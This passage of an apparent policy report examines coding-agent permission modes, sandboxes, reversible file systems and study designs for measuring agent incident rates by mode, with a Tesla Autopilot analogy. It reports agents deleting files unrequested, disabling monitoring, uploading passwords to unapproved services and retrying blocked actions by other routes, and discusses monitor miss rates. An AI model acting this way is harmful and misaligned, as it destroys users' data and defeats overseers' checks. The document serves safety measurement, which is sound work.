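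A sandbox protects inattentive users as well as careful ones. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in Zhong and colleagues' study, 42% reached beyond the project. If a sandbox contained that share of the harm in every mode, harmful actions would fall from 898 to about 521 under the old default and from 199 to about 115 under the new one. These estimates are rough, because the public reports are not a representative sample and a sandbox would not contain every such case.

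Keeping users in the default mode is difficult. OpenAI advises them to give the agent access to the specific scratch folders or neighbouring projects they need, so that ordinary work stops triggering permission requests.

Claude Code's network permissions are similarly narrow. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts that a command needs, and if the classifier approves, Claude Code allows access to those hosts for that command only. This might not stop Willison's malicious package, which could send the data to a host that the command had a plausible reason to contact.

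On 30 October, Anthropic added a setting that stops Claude's file-editing tools from writing outside the working directories, whatever the permission mode. The setting does not cover shell commands, so someone worried about `rm -rf ~` still needs the sandbox.

#### Permissive modes only on disposable machines

A developer could block a permissive mode unless the agent is running in a container or virtual machine. Claude Code already does this for users with full administrator rights on Linux and macOS, where it won't start in bypass mode unless it detects a sandbox. Anthropic could extend the check to ordinary users, though this would also block some who are running the agent in isolated machines that the software fails to detect.

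A container protects only what is outside it. If the container holds the password to a live database, the agent can still empty the database. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex deals with this by removing stored secrets before the agent starts. The container can use those secrets and the network during setup to install software, but the agent then works offline unless the user has allowed internet access.

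#### Administrator locks

Companies can remove the permissive option. Claude Code lets an administrator disable bypass mode or auto mode, or fix the starting mode for everyone, and Codex greys out the modes that an organisation forbids.

Which mode remains makes an enormous difference. The table extends the main example, assuming that every dangerous action that gets through does harm on an ordinary machine and none does harm on a disposable one:

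| Policy | Harmful actions per 1,000 attempts |
| :--- | ---: |
| Manual default, 25% of use in bypass | 898 |
| Manual default, bypass locked | 864 |
| Manual default, 25% in bypass on disposable machines only | 648 |
| Auto default, 10% in bypass | 199 |
| Auto default, bypass locked | 110 |
| Auto default, 10% in bypass on disposable machines only | 99 |

A company that bans bypass mode and leaves its staff with manual approval prevents less than 4% of the harm. The reduction may be even smaller, because people who can't turn the prompts off may write broad allow rules instead. Individual subscribers have no administrator, so locks don't affect them.

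#### Permission that expires

Someone who needs bypass mode for one awkward job may save it as the default and forget about it. Starting Claude Code with a flag limits the mode to one session, but saving it in the user's settings applies it to every later terminal session. A developer could make the mode expire after an hour and switch the user back to a reviewed mode. If the job takes two hours of a 40-hour week, expiry would cut unchecked time by 95%. It would prevent less than 95% of the harm if the job is also the riskiest work of the week.

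Codex has an even narrower form of permission. After Auto-review denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account when it checks the retry, but can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. A frustrated user can therefore get past a wrong decision without turning on Full Access.

#### File changes that users can undo

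Who approved a deletion matters much more when the user can't reverse it. Claude Code's `/rewind` command restores earlier versions of files, but Anthropic notes that it does not undo changes made through Bash, so it would not bring back `old-results` after `rm -rf`.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that also covers shell commands. It holds all the agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files unchanged until the user commits the changes. The agent cannot commit them itself. If the agent deletes `old-results`, the folder disappears from the agent's view, but the original stays on the disk. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of changes and can reject them.

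YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can notice and undo mistakes. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In the other three, the change looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed fewer responses from the user.

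This approach replaces many small decisions with one larger one, which people may handle better. Claude Code users, for example, push back on plans far more often than on permission prompts. But people could still approve a long list of changes without reading it, especially at the end of a working day.

No file system can undo a password leak, so YoloFS asks the user before a program reads sensitive files. YoloFS also can't restore a remote database. It runs only on Linux, so it could not have protected the Mac files that Shumer lost in July.

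## How to measure and report incident rates by mode

Carmakers ran into this measurement problem before AI developers did. Many cars have a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and the driver decides when to switch it on. Drivers tend to use it on roads where crashes are rare anyway, so a low crash rate with the system on may be due to the roads rather than the system.

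### Autopilot before and after adjustment

Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports in 2018. The reports gave the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot, its driver assistance system, and for cars using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. From July 2018 to March 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot was on average 43% lower.

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated how much of this gap came from the choice of road. In a study that included 25 Teslas, 93% of miles with Autopilot and 30% of miles without it were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways. A larger study of American drivers had found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways. Goodall assumed that this ratio held for Teslas and calculated what the crash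 rates with and without Autopilot would have been if 28% of the miles in each mode had been on freeways, as in the larger study.

In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *f* is its crash rate on freeways, then

0.93*f* + (0.07 × 2.01*f*) = 23.9

This gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. With 28% of miles on freeways, the Autopilot rate rises to (0.28 × 22.3) + (0.72 × 44.9) = 38.6. The rate without Autopilot hardly changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its freeway share of 30% is already close to 28%. These standardised rates hold road type fixed instead of permission mode.

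The averages below come from Goodall's figures for all eleven quarters:

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Active safety features only | Autopilot's advantage |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| As Tesla reported them | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% |

Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners include few of the youngest drivers, who crash most, so reweighting the data to match the national mix of ages raised the crash rates by about 11%. This did not narrow the gap further, because Goodall had only one set of ages for all Tesla owners and applied it to both kinds of driving. If older owners use Autopilot more than younger ones do, the adjustment does not correct for that.

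Even the remaining 10% may not be due to Autopilot. Drivers often switch it off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which are riskier moments, and some features don't work in rain or snow. In two of the eleven quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

Tesla later made its figures harder to use. In January 2023 it revised its past reports and merged the two groups of cars without Autopilot, those with active safety features and those without. The merged crash rate should lie between the two old rates, since it is an average of them. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) shows that it was higher than both in eight of eleven quarters. Tesla had also removed some crashes and corrected some mileage records, but it published only rates, so nobody outside the company could work out what had changed.

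### What US crash reports record

Police reports do not record whether a driver assistance system was on, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers to report this since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so a crash still counts as one with driver assistance if the driver grabs the wheel two seconds before impact. The system also counts as on if the driver tried to switch it on, even if the car rejected the attempt. Manufacturers must report such a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user.

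NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require manufacturers to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the data, warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for exposure. It also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

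*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, the most in any month. Without the number of miles driven, the record could mean that the software became more dangerous or just that people used it more. The mix of roads was also changing. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentary critical of the company, the share of miles driven off the highway in Tesla's reports on its newer Full Self-Driving system rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If those miles carry twice the crash risk of highway miles, as in the study that Goodall used, this shift alone would raise the pooled crash rate by about 4%.

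### Where agents differ from cars

Goodall's figures compare a machine with a human driver, because switching on Autopilot changes who drives. Changing an agent's permission mode changes who checks the work, but the same model still does it. Comparing permission modes therefore measures how much the checking helps.

The direction of the bias is also harder to predict for agents, because users can run a permissive mode in a disposable container or on a live server. Tesla recommended Autopilot only for freeways during the years Goodall studied, so it was reasonable to expect that Autopilot's raw crash rate made it look safer than it was. There also seems to be no equivalent for agents of the study that gave Goodall the ratio of 2.01, so a developer would have to measure for itself how much more often agents do harm on live systems than in containers.

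It is easier to determine which mode an incident happened in with agents, because the software can log the permission mode for every tool call and no 30-second window is needed. But the mode logged at the time of the incident may differ from the mode in which its cause arose. For example, an agent might write a faulty cleanup script in a permissive mode, and the user might approve running it an hour later in manual approval mode.

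Adjustment can only correct for differences that somebody has measured. Four study designs rely on it less, though each replaces it with other assumptions.

### Randomly offering a mode

A developer can choose at random which users are offered a safer mode, even though it can't reasonably order a random half of them to run agents without checks. For example, Anthropic could have shown its one-time prompt to switch to auto mode first to a random half of the people who had already chosen another default. The two groups would have had similar skills, tasks, machines and backups.

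In an invented trial, everyone runs the same number of sessions. Of the people offered reviewed mode, 40% use it. Of the rest, 10% find it on their own. The group with the offer has 8.8 incidents per 100,000 sessions and the other group has 9.7. The offer changed the mode of 30 people in every 100, and those 30 have to account for the whole difference:

(9.7 − 8.8) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 3

Reviewed mode therefore prevented 3 incidents per 100,000 sessions among users who switched to it because of the offer. The developer has to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, because comparing those who accepted with those who declined would reintroduce self-selection.

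The calculation assumes that the offer affects harm only by changing the mode. That assumption would fail if the offer also frightened people into making backups. The calculation also assumes that nobody avoids reviewed mode because of the offer. The result applies only to people who switch when asked, not to the 60% who turned the offer down, who may do the riskiest work.

Incidents are so rare that the trial would have to be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly

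*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two incident rates per session, here 0.000097 and 0.000088. This gives about 18 million sessions per group. Even if a trial of that size found exactly these rates, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about 1 to 5 fewer incidents per 100,000 sessions. Incidents also cluster, because some people's set-ups are more dangerous than others'. If each person ran 100 sessions and the correlation between one person's sessions were 0.01, the trial would need about twice as many.

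The study needs far fewer sessions if the offer persuades more users to choose reviewed mode. If reviewed mode prevents 3 incidents per 100,000 sessions for everyone, and everyone offered it used it while nobody else did, the rates would be 7 per 100,000 with the offer and 10 without it. About 1.5 million sessions per group would then be enough to detect the difference. Making reviewed mode the default for a random half of new accounts would come closer to that split in usage than a prompt would.

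The developer could also count something more common than serious harm, such as dangerous commands that ran, whether or not they destroyed anything valuable. If these were 100 times as common and reviewed mode reduced them by the same proportion, the trial would need only about 180,000 sessions per group. But a reviewer might stop many trivial mistakes and few disastrous ones, and the smaller trial would not detect this difference.

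### Comparing groups during a staggered rollout

Anthropic changed the default for some plans several weeks before others. For those weeks, analysts can use the plans still on the old default to estimate what would have happened without the change.

Suppose incidents per 100,000 sessions fell from 12 to 8 on the early plans after the new default arrived, and from 6 to 5 on the later plans. The new default can't explain the fall on the later plans, but a better model might, and it would have helped the early plans too. Subtracting the later plans' fall of 1 from the early plans' fall of 4 leaves 3 incidents per 100,000 sessions that the new default appears to have prevented.

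Comparing proportional changes gives a smaller estimate. The later plans' rate fell by a sixth, and the same proportional fall would have taken the early plans' rate from 12 to 10. It fell to 8, so the new default appears to have prevented 2 incidents instead of 3. The first calculation assumes that both rates would have fallen by the same amount without the new default, while the second assumes that they would have fallen by the same proportion. Several months of earlier data could show which assumption had been more accurate, though neither has to keep holding.

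Anything else that changed for only one group would distort the result. For example, some individual and Team users might have switched to auto mode only because classifier charges ended. Enterprise customers who opted in early would make the later plans look more like the early ones and hide part of the benefit.

As in the trial, the developer should count every session on each plan, including sessions from people who kept their old mode. The result describes people on the early plans whose mode changed because of the new default. It may not apply to companies on the later plans, where administrators set permissions and colleagues review code. A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by randomising the order in which accounts within each plan get the new default.

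A before-and-after comparison also needs good exposure data for both periods. In January 2017 NHTSA reported that Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* examined the underlying data, obtained through a lawsuit, and concluded that the claim was not well-founded. The problem was in the records of each car's mileage when Tesla installed the software, which is needed to divide the car's driving correctly between the two periods.

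### Running a reviewing model silently

In this design, a reviewing model judges each action in a permissive session but doesn't block anything, so the user keeps working as before. The developer learns which actions the reviewer would have stopped and, because those actions still run, what their consequences were.

If a million permissive sessions contained 200 incidents, and the reviewer would have blocked the damaging command in 150 of them, reviewed mode could have prevented up to 75% of the incidents. The true figure could be lower, because a blocked agent often tries another way. If the agent would have done the same damage by another route in 30 of the 150 cases, reviewed mode would have prevented 60%. The developer can't determine this from the log, because the session would have gone differently in reviewed mode after the first blocked action. The developer should also count the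 harmless actions that the reviewer would have blocked, because blocking too many would drive people back to a permissive mode.

This design assumes that the silent reviewer gets the same information it would in a real reviewed session, and that users wouldn't behave differently if they knew a reviewer was working. Its result describes the people who choose permissive modes. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions did not include a group of these users, and a random offer measures the effect only on those who accept it.

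The developer also needs a way of finding harm that doesn't depend on the reviewer. If it counts only the incidents that the reviewer flagged, the reviewer will appear to catch 100% of them. User reports and a separate monitor can supply more cases, but monitors miss things too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitor flagged 21 real internal transcripts, which staff had labelled as severe, as severe 97.6% of the time, but only 69% of the time on 63 borderline cases. To simulate unanticipated misbehaviour, OpenAI also removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then graded less than half of the severe cases as severe, though it still gave 95% of them at least the next grade down.

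Keeping the reviewer silent raises an ethical problem. If it recognises `rm -rf ~` before the command runs, the developer should not let the user's home directory be deleted for the sake of a cleaner statistic. The developer could let the reviewer block the few most destructive kinds of command and report those separately, or run the reviewer on stored sessions after they end, which would require storing more of users' work.

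OpenAI may already have much of the monitoring needed to measure incident rates by mode. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool use in the model's external deployment. If the logs also record permission modes, OpenAI could count flagged actions and exposure in each mode.

### Replaying the same sessions with different models

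When a new model comes out, its users and their tasks may also change. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this problem by giving two models the same work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages. A new model writes the next response, and a grading model checks it for misbehaviour.

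Agents make this harder because they use tools, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the result of each command instead. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff, using a judging model that tried to tell each simulated continuation from the real one. The judging model mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had all these aids, and 11.6% of the time when it had none. Guessing would give 50%.

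OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the GPT-5.6 system card. The fixed openings came from OpenAI staff's use of GPT-5.5 and a nearly final version of Sol, and a monitor graded the last turn for severity from 0 to 4. Sol took more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5. These included unrequested deletions, disabling monitoring systems, and uploading passwords or private code to unapproved services. Severity 4 was for behaviour that was part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI observed none from Sol.

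This comparison is better evidence about the model than the deletions that users reported in July, because the people and tasks were the same for both models. OpenAI also found an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI staff use widely.

According to the card, these results do not directly measure safety outside OpenAI, because outside use differs from internal use. OpenAI's staff may give agents harder tasks, work in better-protected systems, or notice trouble sooner. The simulation was also less convincing than in the best test by Williams and colleagues. The judge chose Sol's simulated continuation over the real one 42% of the time.

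Deployment simulation predicts the direction of a change better than its exact size. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for ChatGPT with what happened after release. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases. But one misbehaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as predicted. Rare disasters are even harder to predict, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

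A developer could adapt the method to compare permission modes by taking the openings of permissive sessions and having a model continue each one twice, once with a reviewer that can block actions and once without. The user, task and model would then be the same in both runs. Manual approval would be much harder to simulate, because the developer would have to predict what a tired person would click.

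| Design | Main assumption | Whom the result describes |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Random offer | The offer affects harm only by changing the mode | People who switch when offered the mode |
| Staggered rollout | Without the change, both groups would have followed the same trend | People on the early plans whose mode the default changed |
| Silent reviewer | The developer can work out what a blocked agent would have done next | People who choose permissive modes |
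| Replayed sessions | The openings and simulated tools resemble future use | People whose sessions supplied the openings |

A developer could use more than one of these methods. Replaying sessions before a release can show whether the new model attempts more dangerous actions, and offering a reviewed mode to randomly chosen users after the release can show how much harm that mode prevents. Only the random offer and the rollout measure what happens when real people change modes.

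### What newer system cards report

The figures in recent system cards are mostly about models. OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-6 Astra that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags. In the earlier test of GPT-5.5, the rate of severity 3 actions was 0.01%. At that rate, 54,000 tasks would produce only about five such actions, and a halving could easily be due to chance. But Sol's rate was higher than GPT-5.5's, and the Astra comparison may also include less severe actions, so the number of flags could be much larger.

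Anthropic's system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that certain unwanted actions, all aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent can produce many in one session. If each session has 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that almost 1% of sessions contain such an action.

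None of these figures is broken down by permission mode. They help readers compare models, but a user deciding whether to turn off approval needs to know the incident rate among users who have turned it off.

### A sample report

The table below uses invented numbers to show what a developer could publish every quarter for one model in one product. An incident here is damage or data loss that the user did not ask for. A call counts as unchecked if neither a person nor a reviewing model approved it before it ran. Counting unchecked calls shows what each mode allows in practice, which its name may not make clear.

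| | Manual approval | Reviewed mode | Permissive, with sandbox | Permissive, no sandbox | All modes |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Sessions that started in this mode | 2 million | 5 million | 1 million | 2 million | 10 million |
| Tool calls made in this mode | 40 million | 300 million | 100 million | 160 million | 600 million |
| Unchecked calls | 60% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
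| Calls inside a sandbox | 30% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| Calls by users with 50 or more sessions | 40% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Incidents, by mode at the start | 30 | 66 | 10 | 108 | 214 |
| Incidents, by mode at the incident | 16 | 60 | 10 | 128 | 214 |
| Severe: permanent loss or harm to others | 7 | 22 | 2 | 68 | 99 |
| Found by a user's report | 10 | 21 | 1 | 70 | 102 |
| Found by monitoring | 6 | 39 | 9 | 58 | 112 |
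| Incidents per million calls | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.23–0.65 | 0.15–0.26 | 0.05–0.18 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.31–0.41 |
| Standardised rate | | | | | 0.43 |
| 95% interval | | | | | 0.36–0.50 |

The severity and detection rows, and all the rates, use the mode that was active when the incident happened. Counting by starting mode would attribute 30 incidents to manual approval, although only 16 happened in that mode. In the other 14, the user had switched to a permissive mode before the damage occurred.

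The standardised rate uses the previous quarter's shares of tool calls, which were 30% manual approval, 30% reviewed mode, 10% permissive with a sandbox and 30% permissive without one. Suppose the pooled rate that quarter was 0.43. It has now fallen by 17%, to 0.36, but the standardised rate is still 0.43. Users had fewer incidents per call because many moved to safer modes, and the table shows no evidence that the model improved.

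Users chose their own set-ups, so the eightfold difference in the table between permissive mode without a sandbox (0.80) and with one (0.10) may not be due to the sandbox alone. The developer could publish separate tables for new and experienced users, and for live systems and disposable machines. But only one of the four designs could measure how much harm changing modes prevents.

The detection rows help readers judge how complete the counts are. Monitoring found nine of the ten incidents in sandboxed permissive sessions, perhaps because users who can replace a container don't bother to report its loss. If the developer had relied on users' reports, the measured incident rate for that mode would have been a tenth as high. Better monitoring will find more incidents even if nothing has become more dangerous, so the developer should also report when the monitor changed.

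### Privacy, small counts and commercial secrecy

#### Privacy

Most of the table can be filled in without reading what people wrote. The software can log permission modes, sandbox settings and call counts without storing any commands. Grading severity is more intrusive because a person or a model has to examine the session. A developer can have a model grade sessions and release only the totals, and METR's pilot with Anthropic showed that outside researchers can analyse conversations without reading them.

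Small counts in a table can still identify people. If a table reports one destroyed database among the users of an uncommon setting, colleagues may recognise the company. Statistical agencies often withhold or merge very small counts, and a developer could do the same with breakdowns finer than the main modes. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, which give more detail than this table would, but it withholds the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number and the day of the crash.

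Some customers don't let developers keep or examine their data. Williams and colleagues, for example, left Enterprise and API conversations out of their ChatGPT study and used other conversations only if the users had allowed their data to improve models. A public report should state what share of all use it covers, because companies with strict privacy rules may also run their agents differently.

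#### Small counts

A rate based on ten incidents is uncertain, but it should still be published, with its interval. If a mode has no incidents in a million calls, the upper bound is about 3 per million, and readers can judge whether that is low enough for their work. The intervals in the table assume that incidents are independent, so they would be too narrow if one faulty release deleted forty people's files.

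If the model and software have stayed the same, combining several quarters gives steadier rates. Combining modes would also give a larger count, but it would hide the differences between modes that the report is meant to show.

Missed incidents are a bigger problem than chance variation. Suppose the developer checks a random 10,000 of the sessions that nobody flagged and finds no harm. The upper bound is then about 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions, or about 3,000 missed incidents among ten million sessions, compared with the 214 in the table. A more efficient check would sample only sessions where the agent deleted or overwrote files or changed a remote system. If there were 200,000 of these, finding no harm in a random 10,000 would lower the upper bound to about 60 missed incidents among them. This check would not find a password leaked in some other kind of session.

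#### Commercial secrecy

Developers may not want competitors to know how much people use their agents. Publishing rates and intervals without the totals would only partly hide this, because readers can estimate the totals from them. A rate of 0.20 incidents per million calls, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.26, implies about 60 incidents and 300 million calls. A developer could round its totals, or publish them a few months late, when they would be less useful to a competitor. The shares of use in each mode reveal less, and Anthropic has already published one such figure, the share of sessions that start in bypass mode.

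NHTSA's order lets manufacturers request confidentiality for only three parts of a crash report: the name or version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These can be the most informative parts. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted why two of its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes before people died. A similar rule for agents could keep the mode, sandbox, severity and exposure public, and let developers withhold details of how a reviewer works if attackers could exploit them.

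Outside researchers can do only a little without the developers' data. Williams and colleagues tried deployment simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's private conversations, which is still useful for chatbots. But WildChat contains ordinary conversations from 2023 and 2024, with no record of permission modes, sandboxes or commands run on people's computers.

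A developer that publishes first may also look worse than competitors that publish nothing, especially if its monitoring is good. This disadvantage would shrink if every developer used the same severity scale and unit of exposure, and reported incidents found by users separately from those found by monitors. Readers could then more easily tell whether a high count came from thorough monitoring or a dangerous product.
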